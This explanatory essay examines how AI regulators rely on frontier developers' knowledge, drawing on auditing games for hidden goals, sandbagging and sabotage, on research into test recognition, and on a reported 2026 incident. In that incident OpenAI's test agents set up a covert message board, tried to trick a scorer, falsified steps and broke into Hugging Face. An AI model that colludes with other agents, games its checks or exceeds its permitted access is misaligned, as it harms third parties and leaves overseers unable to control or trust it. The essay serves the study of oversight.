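# How AI regulators depend on what frontier developers know

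## What does it mean for a regulator to depend on a developer's knowledge?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. These frontier developers hold most of the detailed knowledge about what goes into the models and what they produce. The European Union and California now have laws that bind the developers, and Britain and the United States run institutes that test their models. The officials who do this work learn much of what they know from the companies themselves. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means having to believe something because another party says so, without being able to check the grounds for it.

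### Checking one claim

Suppose a developer states that its new model gives no serious help to someone building a biological weapon. Statements of this kind usually appear in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. An official could simply accept the statement. To check it, the official would need at least:

1. A definition of "serious help". Evaluators usually speak of uplift, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains as the assistance a model gives beyond what the user already knows. Somebody still has to decide how much uplift is serious, and whether the user in question is a curious student or a trained virologist.
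2. The test questions, the model's answers, and the results of people who attempted the same tasks without the model.
3. An account of the elicitation, meaning the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. A low score can come from a weak model or from a half-hearted tester.
4. The exact version tested. Developers save many checkpoints (copies of a model from different points in its training), and the one in the test need not be the one on sale.
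5. The training data, or at least the rules for filtering it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, cite research in which such filtering kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats.
6. Records from after the release: what users asked for, and what got past the safeguards.
7. A person who can read all of this, which means someone at home both in laboratory biology and in language models.

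Outsiders can supply some of these items. Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI models, worked with the US government's testing centre, CAISSI, on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry procedures that could be used for good or harm. Experts chose the questions, evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them, and the makers keep them private so that models can't be trained on them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered correctly about half the time. The best model did so about two-thirds of the time. Even when the models identified a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it.

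That is real evidence from outside a developer's system card, but it covers only part of item 2, for chemistry. A score on written questions also doesn't establish uplift, which depends on what a novice does with the answers in a laboratory. And outsiders cannot obtain the training data, unreleased checkpoints or logs by writing more test questions.

### Hardwig's account, and where it strains

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) described this relation in *Epistemic Dependence*. Person A has evidence for a proposition p. Person B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig argued that B can then rationally believe p, even though B's reasons are not evidence for p. The case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence, and a chain of people who each trust the next has to end with someone who has examined the evidence.

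He added in a footnote that if another person, C, has evidence against p, only A's evidence counts against C's, and B's trust in A adds no weight. An official who believes the biological claim on the developer's word therefore has no evidence of her own to weigh against an outside researcher who reports the opposite.

An official reading a developer's system card can be in a worse position than someone who just hasn't looked at the evidence. The same official may lack the competence to carry out the inquiry, be unable to judge the evidence if the developer hands it over, and not even understand how it supports the card's conclusion.

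Hardwig thought this kind of dependence was unavoidable and mostly sensible. A patient who suspects that a doctor is incompetent would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm it. The patient can ask other doctors, but then has to trust them about the first. Hardwig thought patients who read up on the illness and diagnosed themselves would end up with worse beliefs. Experts also depend on one another. He described a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it came about. So there is nothing odd or shameful in a regulator relying on other people's expertise.

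Hardwig allowed that a layman may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying or will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. He treated these cases as exceptions, though often important ones. But a regulated company has an inherent interest in the outcome, because its answers to an official's questions may decide whether and when its product goes on sale. Bengio and colleagues write that a developer that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. This doesn't imply that the company is lying, but it does mean that the regulator lacks the ordinary reason for trusting an expert, which is that she has no particular stake in what we believe.

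Hardwig also observed that bias does less damage among peers, who can detect it by testing each other's arguments. Laymen can't, so they need a disinterested second opinion. Such opinions are hard to get for frontier models. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which rules out independent replication, and they note that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can use. The people best placed to give a second opinion plausibly work for rival developers, who have interests of their own. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes placing federally funded US research centres between the developers and the deciding agencies, arguing that these centres do not depend on developers for money. In Hardwig's terms, the centres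 are meant to be a trustworthy C, but they would still need A, the developer, to hand over the model.

Refusing to defer does not make the official wiser. Hardwig thought that a layman with no expert opinion to settle a question must either suspend belief or settle it on an admittedly nonrational basis. A private person can often suspend belief without much harm, but if a regulator does so, the model may go on sale anyway.

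### Reports, access, people and definitions

Dependence reaches a regulator through four channels: what the developer reports, what access it grants, who understands the models, and whose definitions everyone uses.

Reports are the most visible channel. Besides system cards, many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that states which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. External checks on whether companies follow them remain limited because most of the frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standardised outside audit exists.

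An official who wants to test a model instead of relying on documents about it needs access to the model. Black-box access only lets a tester send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access lets them inspect the model's internals, training and records. The developer usually decides which kind to give and for how long. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the US government asks participating developers to make certain models available to it for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. Participation is voluntary, so this access also depends on the developers' cooperation.

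Few people can interpret a test result, and they move between the companies and the institutions that monitor them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a university project that scores companies on what they disclose, notes that one of its lead authors took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. The *International AI Safety Report* has an independent writing team with full discretion over its content, and its reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither tie is improper, and a project that avoided everyone with ties to the developers would probably have much less expertise.

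Regulators also depend on developers' definitions, though this is easier to overlook. In the frameworks current in late 2025, OpenAI rated a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, Anthropic reserved a level for "substantially increased catastrophic misuse risk", and xAI set thresholds by scores on public benchmarks. Choices like these determine what "serious help" means in the biological claim. Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks give less emphasis to some prominent risks, such as unlawful surveillance, and typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. A regulator who checks whether a company has followed its own framework is therefore accepting the company's view of which risks matter.

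Governments can set the definitions themselves instead of leaving them to developers. Executive Order 14409 does this for hacking ability by having the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) set a classified standard and decide which models meet it. In a Federation of American Scientists publication, Liu objects that no outsider then has the standing or expertise to catch an error. This arrangement ends developers' control of the definition but makes everyone else dependent on the NSA.

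### Facts that outsiders lack and questions that nobody can answer

Company secrecy explains only part of what officials don't know. The *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts wrote or advised on, with nominees from more than 30 countries, separates two problems that public debate tends to treat as one.

Information asymmetries concern facts that somebody already has. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up during development, and how a model did on internal tests. They have legitimate reasons for keeping quiet, such as trade secrets and security, but silence can also hide things like the use of unlicensed material.

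Gaps in scientific understanding concern questions that nobody can yet answer reliably. Developers cannot always predict which behaviours a training run will produce, and researchers often cannot trace why a given input led to a given output. Test results also do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues report, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so an official who had all the scores would still have missed the problem.

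The distinction matters because the remedies differ: a law can force a company to hand over an incident log, but not an explanation that does not exist. The biological claim involves both problems, and the scientific one has been clear since 2025. That year, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. An official with full access to the files would have had the same doubt.

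An outsider may be unable to tell whether she faces an information asymmetry or a gap in the science. When a developer says "We cannot rule it out," it might mean that existing science can't settle the question, that the company stopped testing early, or that it has results it would rather not discuss. Only someone who has seen the company's internal work can tell which of these is true.

Together the two problems produce what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Models improve from month to month, evidence about their risks arrives slowly, and major legislation typically takes years. Policymakers who act early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, and those who wait for firm evidence may leave the public exposed. For example, some existing rules apply to a model according to how much computing power was used to train it. Developers have since found ways to raise a model's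 abilities by using more computing power when it answers, which a threshold based on training may not capture.

The case for waiting depends on why the regulator lacks the information. Research may well fill a scientific gap in time, but waiting alone won't reveal a fact that a company has decided to keep secret. A regulator that waits for evidence from developers also lets them influence how long it waits.

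### What developers hold, and how much they disclose

The table sets out the main kinds of privately held knowledge, with their bearing on the biological claim.

| Held by the developer | What it could show about the claim | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the model learned from dangerous material, or from the test questions | Rarely anyone in full |
| Compute records | How large the training run was, a rough guide to what the model might do | The cloud provider, if the developer rents its hardware; others can only estimate |
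| Checkpoints | Whether the tested version matches the released one | Outside evaluators, if the developer lets them; the public gets released versions at most |
| Internal test results | The full spread of scores, including failed or abandoned tests | The public sees the summary in the system card; some outside evaluators run tests of their own before release |
| Incident logs | Cases in which safeguards failed | EU and Californian rules provide for reports of serious incidents; the rest stays inside |
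| Monitoring records | What real users ask for and obtain | Very few; Bengio and colleagues note how little real interaction data independent researchers can reach |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures public disclosure by scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company states the amount of compute used in the final training run. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release and the effects of that use. They disclosed more about test results, but often too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This overlap bears directly on the biological claim, because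 correct answers are weak evidence of a model's ability if the questions were in its training data.

The real decline was probably smaller than the fall from 58 to 40 suggests. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that the criteria changed between the two editions. The pool of companies changed too. The 2024 edition covered firms that had agreed to report on themselves, whereas in 2025 the researchers had to compile the information for six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Some of the decline is real, though. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. AI21 Labs gave figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025, which a change of criteria can't explain.

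The distribution of scores matters more to a regulator than the average. IBM scored 95, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. All three sell mainly to businesses and do not build the most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and xAI scored 14. Wan and colleagues suspect that the large American developers want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to earn a very good one. IBM's score at least shows that a company can disclose most of these things and stay in business, though a frontier company may have more secrets worth keeping.

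The Index counts only public information, so it misses anything a company tells a government in confidence. It also awards points for disclosures whether or not anyone can verify them, so a company could score 100 and leave regulators just as dependent on its word.

### The public side

Disclosure would help less if the recipients could not work with the material, and regulators have far fewer resources than developers. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The money goes on data, computing power and specialised staff, which are therefore concentrated in a few companies, mostly in the United States and China. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety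 are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), so one leading model costs at least as much as two decades of the centre's budget.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a unit of the US Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests frontier models for the government with roughly eight times the funding. Neither has a regulator's power to enforce rules. The EU AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

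People who worry about AI regulators often speak of regulatory capture, which usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry's interest instead of the public's. Epistemic dependence is a different condition, because an official devoted to the public may still have no means of checking the biological claim. Capture also doesn't require ignorance, since officials can understand the models perfectly and still give in to the companies. Information capture involves both problems. A company gains influence by controlling, flooding or framing the information a regulator works with, which can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

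CAISSI's situation in the autumn of 2026 shows why it helps to distinguish capture from dependence. According to ABC News, the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had begun reporting informally to an office of the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials there. Critics fear that the centre's findings could now be softened to suit the technology industry, which is a worry about capture. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That argument is about dependence, and both it and the critics' fear could prove right.

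## Do developers understand their own models much better than outsiders do?

Proposals to make developers tell regulators more assume that developers have the knowledge to pass on. Whether they do depends on what regulators want to know. Developers know far more than outsiders about what went into a model (the data, the training tasks, the rewards), because they hold the records. They know moderately more about how it behaves, but outsiders with good access have learned a lot in a few days, and developers have missed serious misbehaviour by their own models. They know only slightly more about why a model behaves as it does, and most of that advantage comes from the training records rather than from a deeper understanding of how the models work.

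### What access is worth

Researchers can measure the value of access by hiding something in a model and asking people to find it. In an alignment auditing game, one group trains a model to have a secret objective or an unwanted behavior, and a second group investigates the model without knowing what the first group did. ("Alignment" means that a model's goals and behavior match what its developers intend.) Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in 2025, and several later experiments follow its design.

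Access to training data helps an auditor a great deal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game played with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that has dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips, all driven by one hidden motivation. The auditor wins by naming the motivation. In Anthropic's earlier experiments with this game, some tools for inspecting the model's internals let the auditor win, but they worked by helping the auditor trace the habits back to the training data. When Anthropic withheld the data, auditors with such tools won less than 3% of the time. A newer tool raised this to between 12% and 15%. Much of the earlier tools' success therefore came from helping auditors find the right training documents, which regulators rarely see. Anthropic calls the game a toy and warns that in real cases the responsible data may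 be extremely rare or may not exist, in which case the developer would lose much of its advantage too.

Access to a model's internals helps less than one might expect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They also trained the versions not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator, running on one of Anthropic's smaller models, then tried 16 times with each set of tools to identify each version's hidden behaviour. A try succeeded if one of its ten guesses was right.

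The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of tries with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, a black-box method that uses a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. The white-box tools helped somewhat on the easiest versions and made almost no difference on versions that had learned their behaviour from sample conversations. One white-box tool, which pushes the model's internal state towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. A human expert might get more out of white-box access, since the AI investigator often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. The rates also depend heavily on which behaviours researchers plant and how well they train the model to hide them. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

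Permission to train the model matters more, at least for learning what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that conceal their true abilities during tests. The researchers, most of them at UK AISI, split into a red team and a blue team. The red team built five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team spent 160 person-hours studying the models' transcripts, prompts and internals, but classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. Random guessing would have done better on average. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

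The training was useful in a way the score doesn't reflect, because a single worked example of the test task was enough to restore both underperforming models to full strength. An official who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs to see that full strength, but doesn't need to know whether the model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and ten models across all their games, and they caution that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for some other reason. Still, a developer can always train its own model this way, and outsiders can do so only with the developer's consent.

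Developers also know how their own staff use a model. Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build later ones, so a model that sabotaged this work could do lasting harm. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the company's pre-release audit would catch such a model, using three saboteurs trained on data from real internal use. These models would delete data or break code in Anthropic's own work but mostly behave normally elsewhere. Without realistic examples of that work, an auditor would have had trouble telling them from the two harmless models in the trial.

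Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours and the output of an automated auditor, which had generated about 2,100 transcripts. He classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor on its own flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded incriminating behavior by the other two, but this was obscured when it averaged over thousands of transcripts. Bowman found the behavior by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Knowing where to look is partly a tacit skill. The trial is good evidence that insiders can catch a model that doesn't try to hide, though Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that this is the easy case.

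### The attack on Hugging Face

These games use problems that researchers planted. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. For a week, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents had done it.

An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, and it had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

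There had been signs for two months. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI recounts that agents in training began leaving one another notes in a shared software store in May. Later that month an internal team saw an agent exchanging these notes, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity made the store fail completely, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and repaired it, and the cyber tests resumed on July 7. The leaders of incident response did not understand at the time that the message board existed or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described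 this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them.

OpenAI's agents set up a new message board on July 8. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran their own code on 41 of its server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on July 16 without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

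On July 19 OpenAI received an alert about agents interfering with its own infrastructure. While investigating on July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them in its response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the affair. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible for the attack and told the public on July 21.

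A developer can hold records of what its agents did without knowing what is in them. OpenAI had such records, and some of its employees had seen parts of the problem in May and June, but the victim noticed the attack first.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then let outsiders visit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they did.

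The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than three people could read. They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. This used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, but METR took no payment. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

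They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the prescribed way, and the attack grew out of their search for a way to trick the test's automatic scorer. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because it might help the group. Around 7% of the transcripts contained steps that the agents had falsified, apparently as small trials of the method.

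OpenAI and METR gave different explanations of the agents' motives. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report likewise describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR, which published on the same day as OpenAI, concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the scorer worked. With 700 agents, both explanations may be partly true. Although OpenAI owned all the records and METR's three visitors had only six days of reading, it isn't obvious that OpenAI's explanation is better.

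METR acknowledges limits to its findings. Its AI readers overlooked a large amount of data for one draft figure, invented differences between two datasets, and tended to side with the agents whose transcripts they were reading. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deceived them. They could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had blocked access to it, which OpenAI said applied to its own researchers too. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI, which supplied the much larger set after they pointed out the gaps.

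The agreed scope covered seven questions and the period from June 26 to July 13. It left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's fixes would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text indicates. METR estimates that a full inquiry into the causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

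The outsiders therefore roughly kept pace with the developer in understanding what the agents did. METR observed that OpenAI's understanding was still changing during the visits, and OpenAI's report drew on METR's work.

To investigate the causes, OpenAI searched millions of training and testing records that METR did not have. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. Nobody could have learned about the training run from the attack transcripts alone. OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were in this group. However, OpenAI made these discoveries after the attack, when it knew what to search for. The findings identify conditions that made the behaviour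 more likely, but they do not fully explain why hundreds of agents took part in something they had themselves described as out of bounds.

### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's agents misbehaved during a test, and anyone reading the logs could see it. It is harder to detect problems in a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it limits developers as much as anyone, because they also learn about their models through tests.

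*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. AUROC is roughly the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the older models tested from the same company. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the scores measure how well models can recognize tests when prompted. They don't establish that a model raises the question on its own during a test.

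Some models do comment on being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose remarks about being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. Such remarks give only a lower bound on awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Using a tool that translates internal states into words, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive behaviour in coding, on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified (a widely used coding benchmark), and in under 1% of real conversations.

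Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal state so that it behaved under test as it did with real users. The same paper cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's statement that it is being tested makes little difference to what it does next. These results are compatible, since Hua and colleagues showed that the problem can exist and the finding by Knecht and colleagues suggests that it may be mild in current models, at least when they say they are being tested.

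It is already hard to vouch for a model that may recognise when it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, disagreed chiefly with the company's confidence that its alignment assessment would pick up misbehaviour. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed. More tests of the same sort would not settle the matter. Developers can, however, compare the tests with a large store of real conversations, which outsiders mostly lack.

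### Reading the reasoning and the internals

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning is the most useful evidence anyone has about why a model did something, and both investigations of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on it. The agents often stated explicitly what they were doing, including when they set out to deceive the scorer.

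But a model's written reasoning is a fragile source of evidence. METR's investigators found fragments of it hard to interpret without a lot of context, and could not work out what some passages meant. Models can also be aware that they are being tested without saying so, which shows that their written reasoning may leave out things relevant to their behaviour. Training can also remove evidence from the text. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform does not need to reason about it in writing. Similarly, if a company rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the model would probably produce it regardless of what it went on to do. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR urged Anthropic to look harder for misaligned reasoning in obscured form.

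If written reasoning becomes less readable, developers will lose this evidence along with everyone else. Outsiders also see less of the reasoning than developers do, because companies treat the raw text as a trade secret. OpenAI let METR print thirty snippets and had the rest paraphrased.

Interpretability researchers try to avoid the problem by studying a model's internals directly. As a model runs, it represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, use two more copies of the model to put these into words. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The two are trained together to bring the reconstruction close to the original, on the theory that a text which allows a good reconstruction must have captured what the activation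 represented.

Anthropic used the method in its checks of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the resulting text suggested that the model was considering how to avoid detection. However, nobody knows the true meaning of an activation, so researchers can't check the text against it. Some texts mention details that were never in the conversation. A researcher can catch these by checking the transcript, but a false statement about the model's motives is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and seeks confirmation from other methods. The method also takes too much compute to run over every word of a long transcript.

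Other tools have had mixed results. In the UK AISI game, probes (simple detectors trained on activations) correctly signalled deception in one of the underperforming models, but they also raised false alarms over harmless quirks such as frequent double negatives. In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recognisable features, helped little on any type of model. So in 2026 interpretability can give researchers leads they would otherwise miss, but it cannot yet provide an explanation that a developer could give a regulator as established fact. Even with Anthropic's new method, auditors without the training data failed to find the hidden motivation at least 85% of the time.

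### When an honest report misleads

In July, OpenAI's logs contained evidence of the attack, and a regulator with copies might have spotted it. The regulator would have needed many capable readers, since three experts who already knew where to look took six days and $400,000 of computing to understand the same events. Even with the logs, the regulator could not have resolved open scientific questions, such as why a model acted as it did or whether it behaved well only because it had recognised a test.

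If an official had asked OpenAI on July 18 whether any of its agents had attacked another company, the staff could have said no in good faith and been wrong. A system card can fail in the same way. Its statement that tests found no sign of sabotage may be true but give little reassurance if the model recognised the tests, or if an automated summary lost the evidence, as happened in Anthropic's trial. Penalties for lying would not prevent either mistake, because nobody lied. An official would learn more by asking how often the developer's methods catch a deliberately planted problem. Anthropic's trial measured this for saboteurs that don't hide, but the games of 2025 and 2026 produced much less reassuring results for models that do.

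## What do developers know that they cannot write down?

Even a developer that wanted to tell a regulator everything could share only what its staff could put into words. Some of what they know is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people acquire by practice and cannot fully express. The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in the 1950s and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "We can know more than we can tell." Most people who ride a bicycle well couldn't explain how they do it, and a list of instructions isn't enough to teach someone else to ride.

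The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) defined tacit knowledge in science as abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in writing. The words "have not been" matter to a regulator because a rule can make a company write down what it never bothered to record. An editorial in Nature describes Western researchers who spent years trying various lubricants on a thread before they could match a Russian group's results. They eventually realised that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, a detail that is easy to write down once somebody knows it matters.

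### Lasers and bombs

Collins's best-known evidence comes from the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members in depth, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories where the technique had come from. Several groups had tried to build the laser using only the considerable literature on it, and nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded that way. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone from it.

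In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one common reason the laser failed. It worked only if the lead between a large capacitor and the top electrode was short. Physicists who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Those who had only the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long.

The inventors could not have solved this by writing better instructions, because they didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. Another laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make, but a British group filed them roughly to shape and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both were completely successful. Scientists also withheld some details deliberately. A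 member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you've done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, looked for tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design. They studied the wartime history of the Los Alamos laboratory, interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, and traced how the bomb spread to other countries. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reports that designers had computer programs of up to a million lines for simulating an explosion, but counted a prediction within 25% of the measured yield as pretty good. They relied on judgement where the programs fell short. A new designer with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully.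 One designer had tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents something close to a textbook on the American bomb, with a sketch, measurements and a detailed description. Soviet designers set out simply to copy the bomb. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, this took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

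This evidence has weaknesses. Part of the Soviet delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. Cruder bombs also need less judgement. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts an experiment in which the Livermore laboratory asked three physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. As MacKenzie acknowledges, some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a motive to stress skills that only testing could maintain. AI developers have a similar motive to say that only people who build models can judge them.

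Documents seem to teach a competent newcomer part of the work. The rest seems to get harder to learn as the work approaches the limit of what anyone can do, and frontier models are by definition at that limit.

### The skills behind a test report

Evidence about AI companies is thinner, and consists mostly of incidents, a few small experiments and what evaluators say. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, takes the most extreme position. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* he claims that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. That is not quite right, because METR's visitors learned a lot from OpenAI's message logs, although they also questioned its staff.

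Elicitation is the clearest example of a skill that reports convey badly. A report can list the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the final score, which is enough for another team to repeat the test. It rarely describes the approaches the testers tried and dropped, or why they thought the last one was good enough. Such choices can change the result completely, as a single worked example did in UK AISI's sandbagging game. To measure the skill, someone would have to give an experienced and an inexperienced team the same model and access, then compare their scores. Such comparisons are hard to find, so it is unclear how many points good elicitation adds.

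Testers also can't easily tell when they have drawn out a model's full ability. People building a TEA laser could see whether it worked, because a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke. When Collins moved on to gravitational-wave detectors, he realised that he had no way of telling which ones worked, because the physicists were still arguing about that. A tester who gets a low score on a dangerous task is in much the same position as those physicists. No independent check shows that the score reflects the model's full ability, so a developer's assurance that it does rests partly on its staff's feel for the model.

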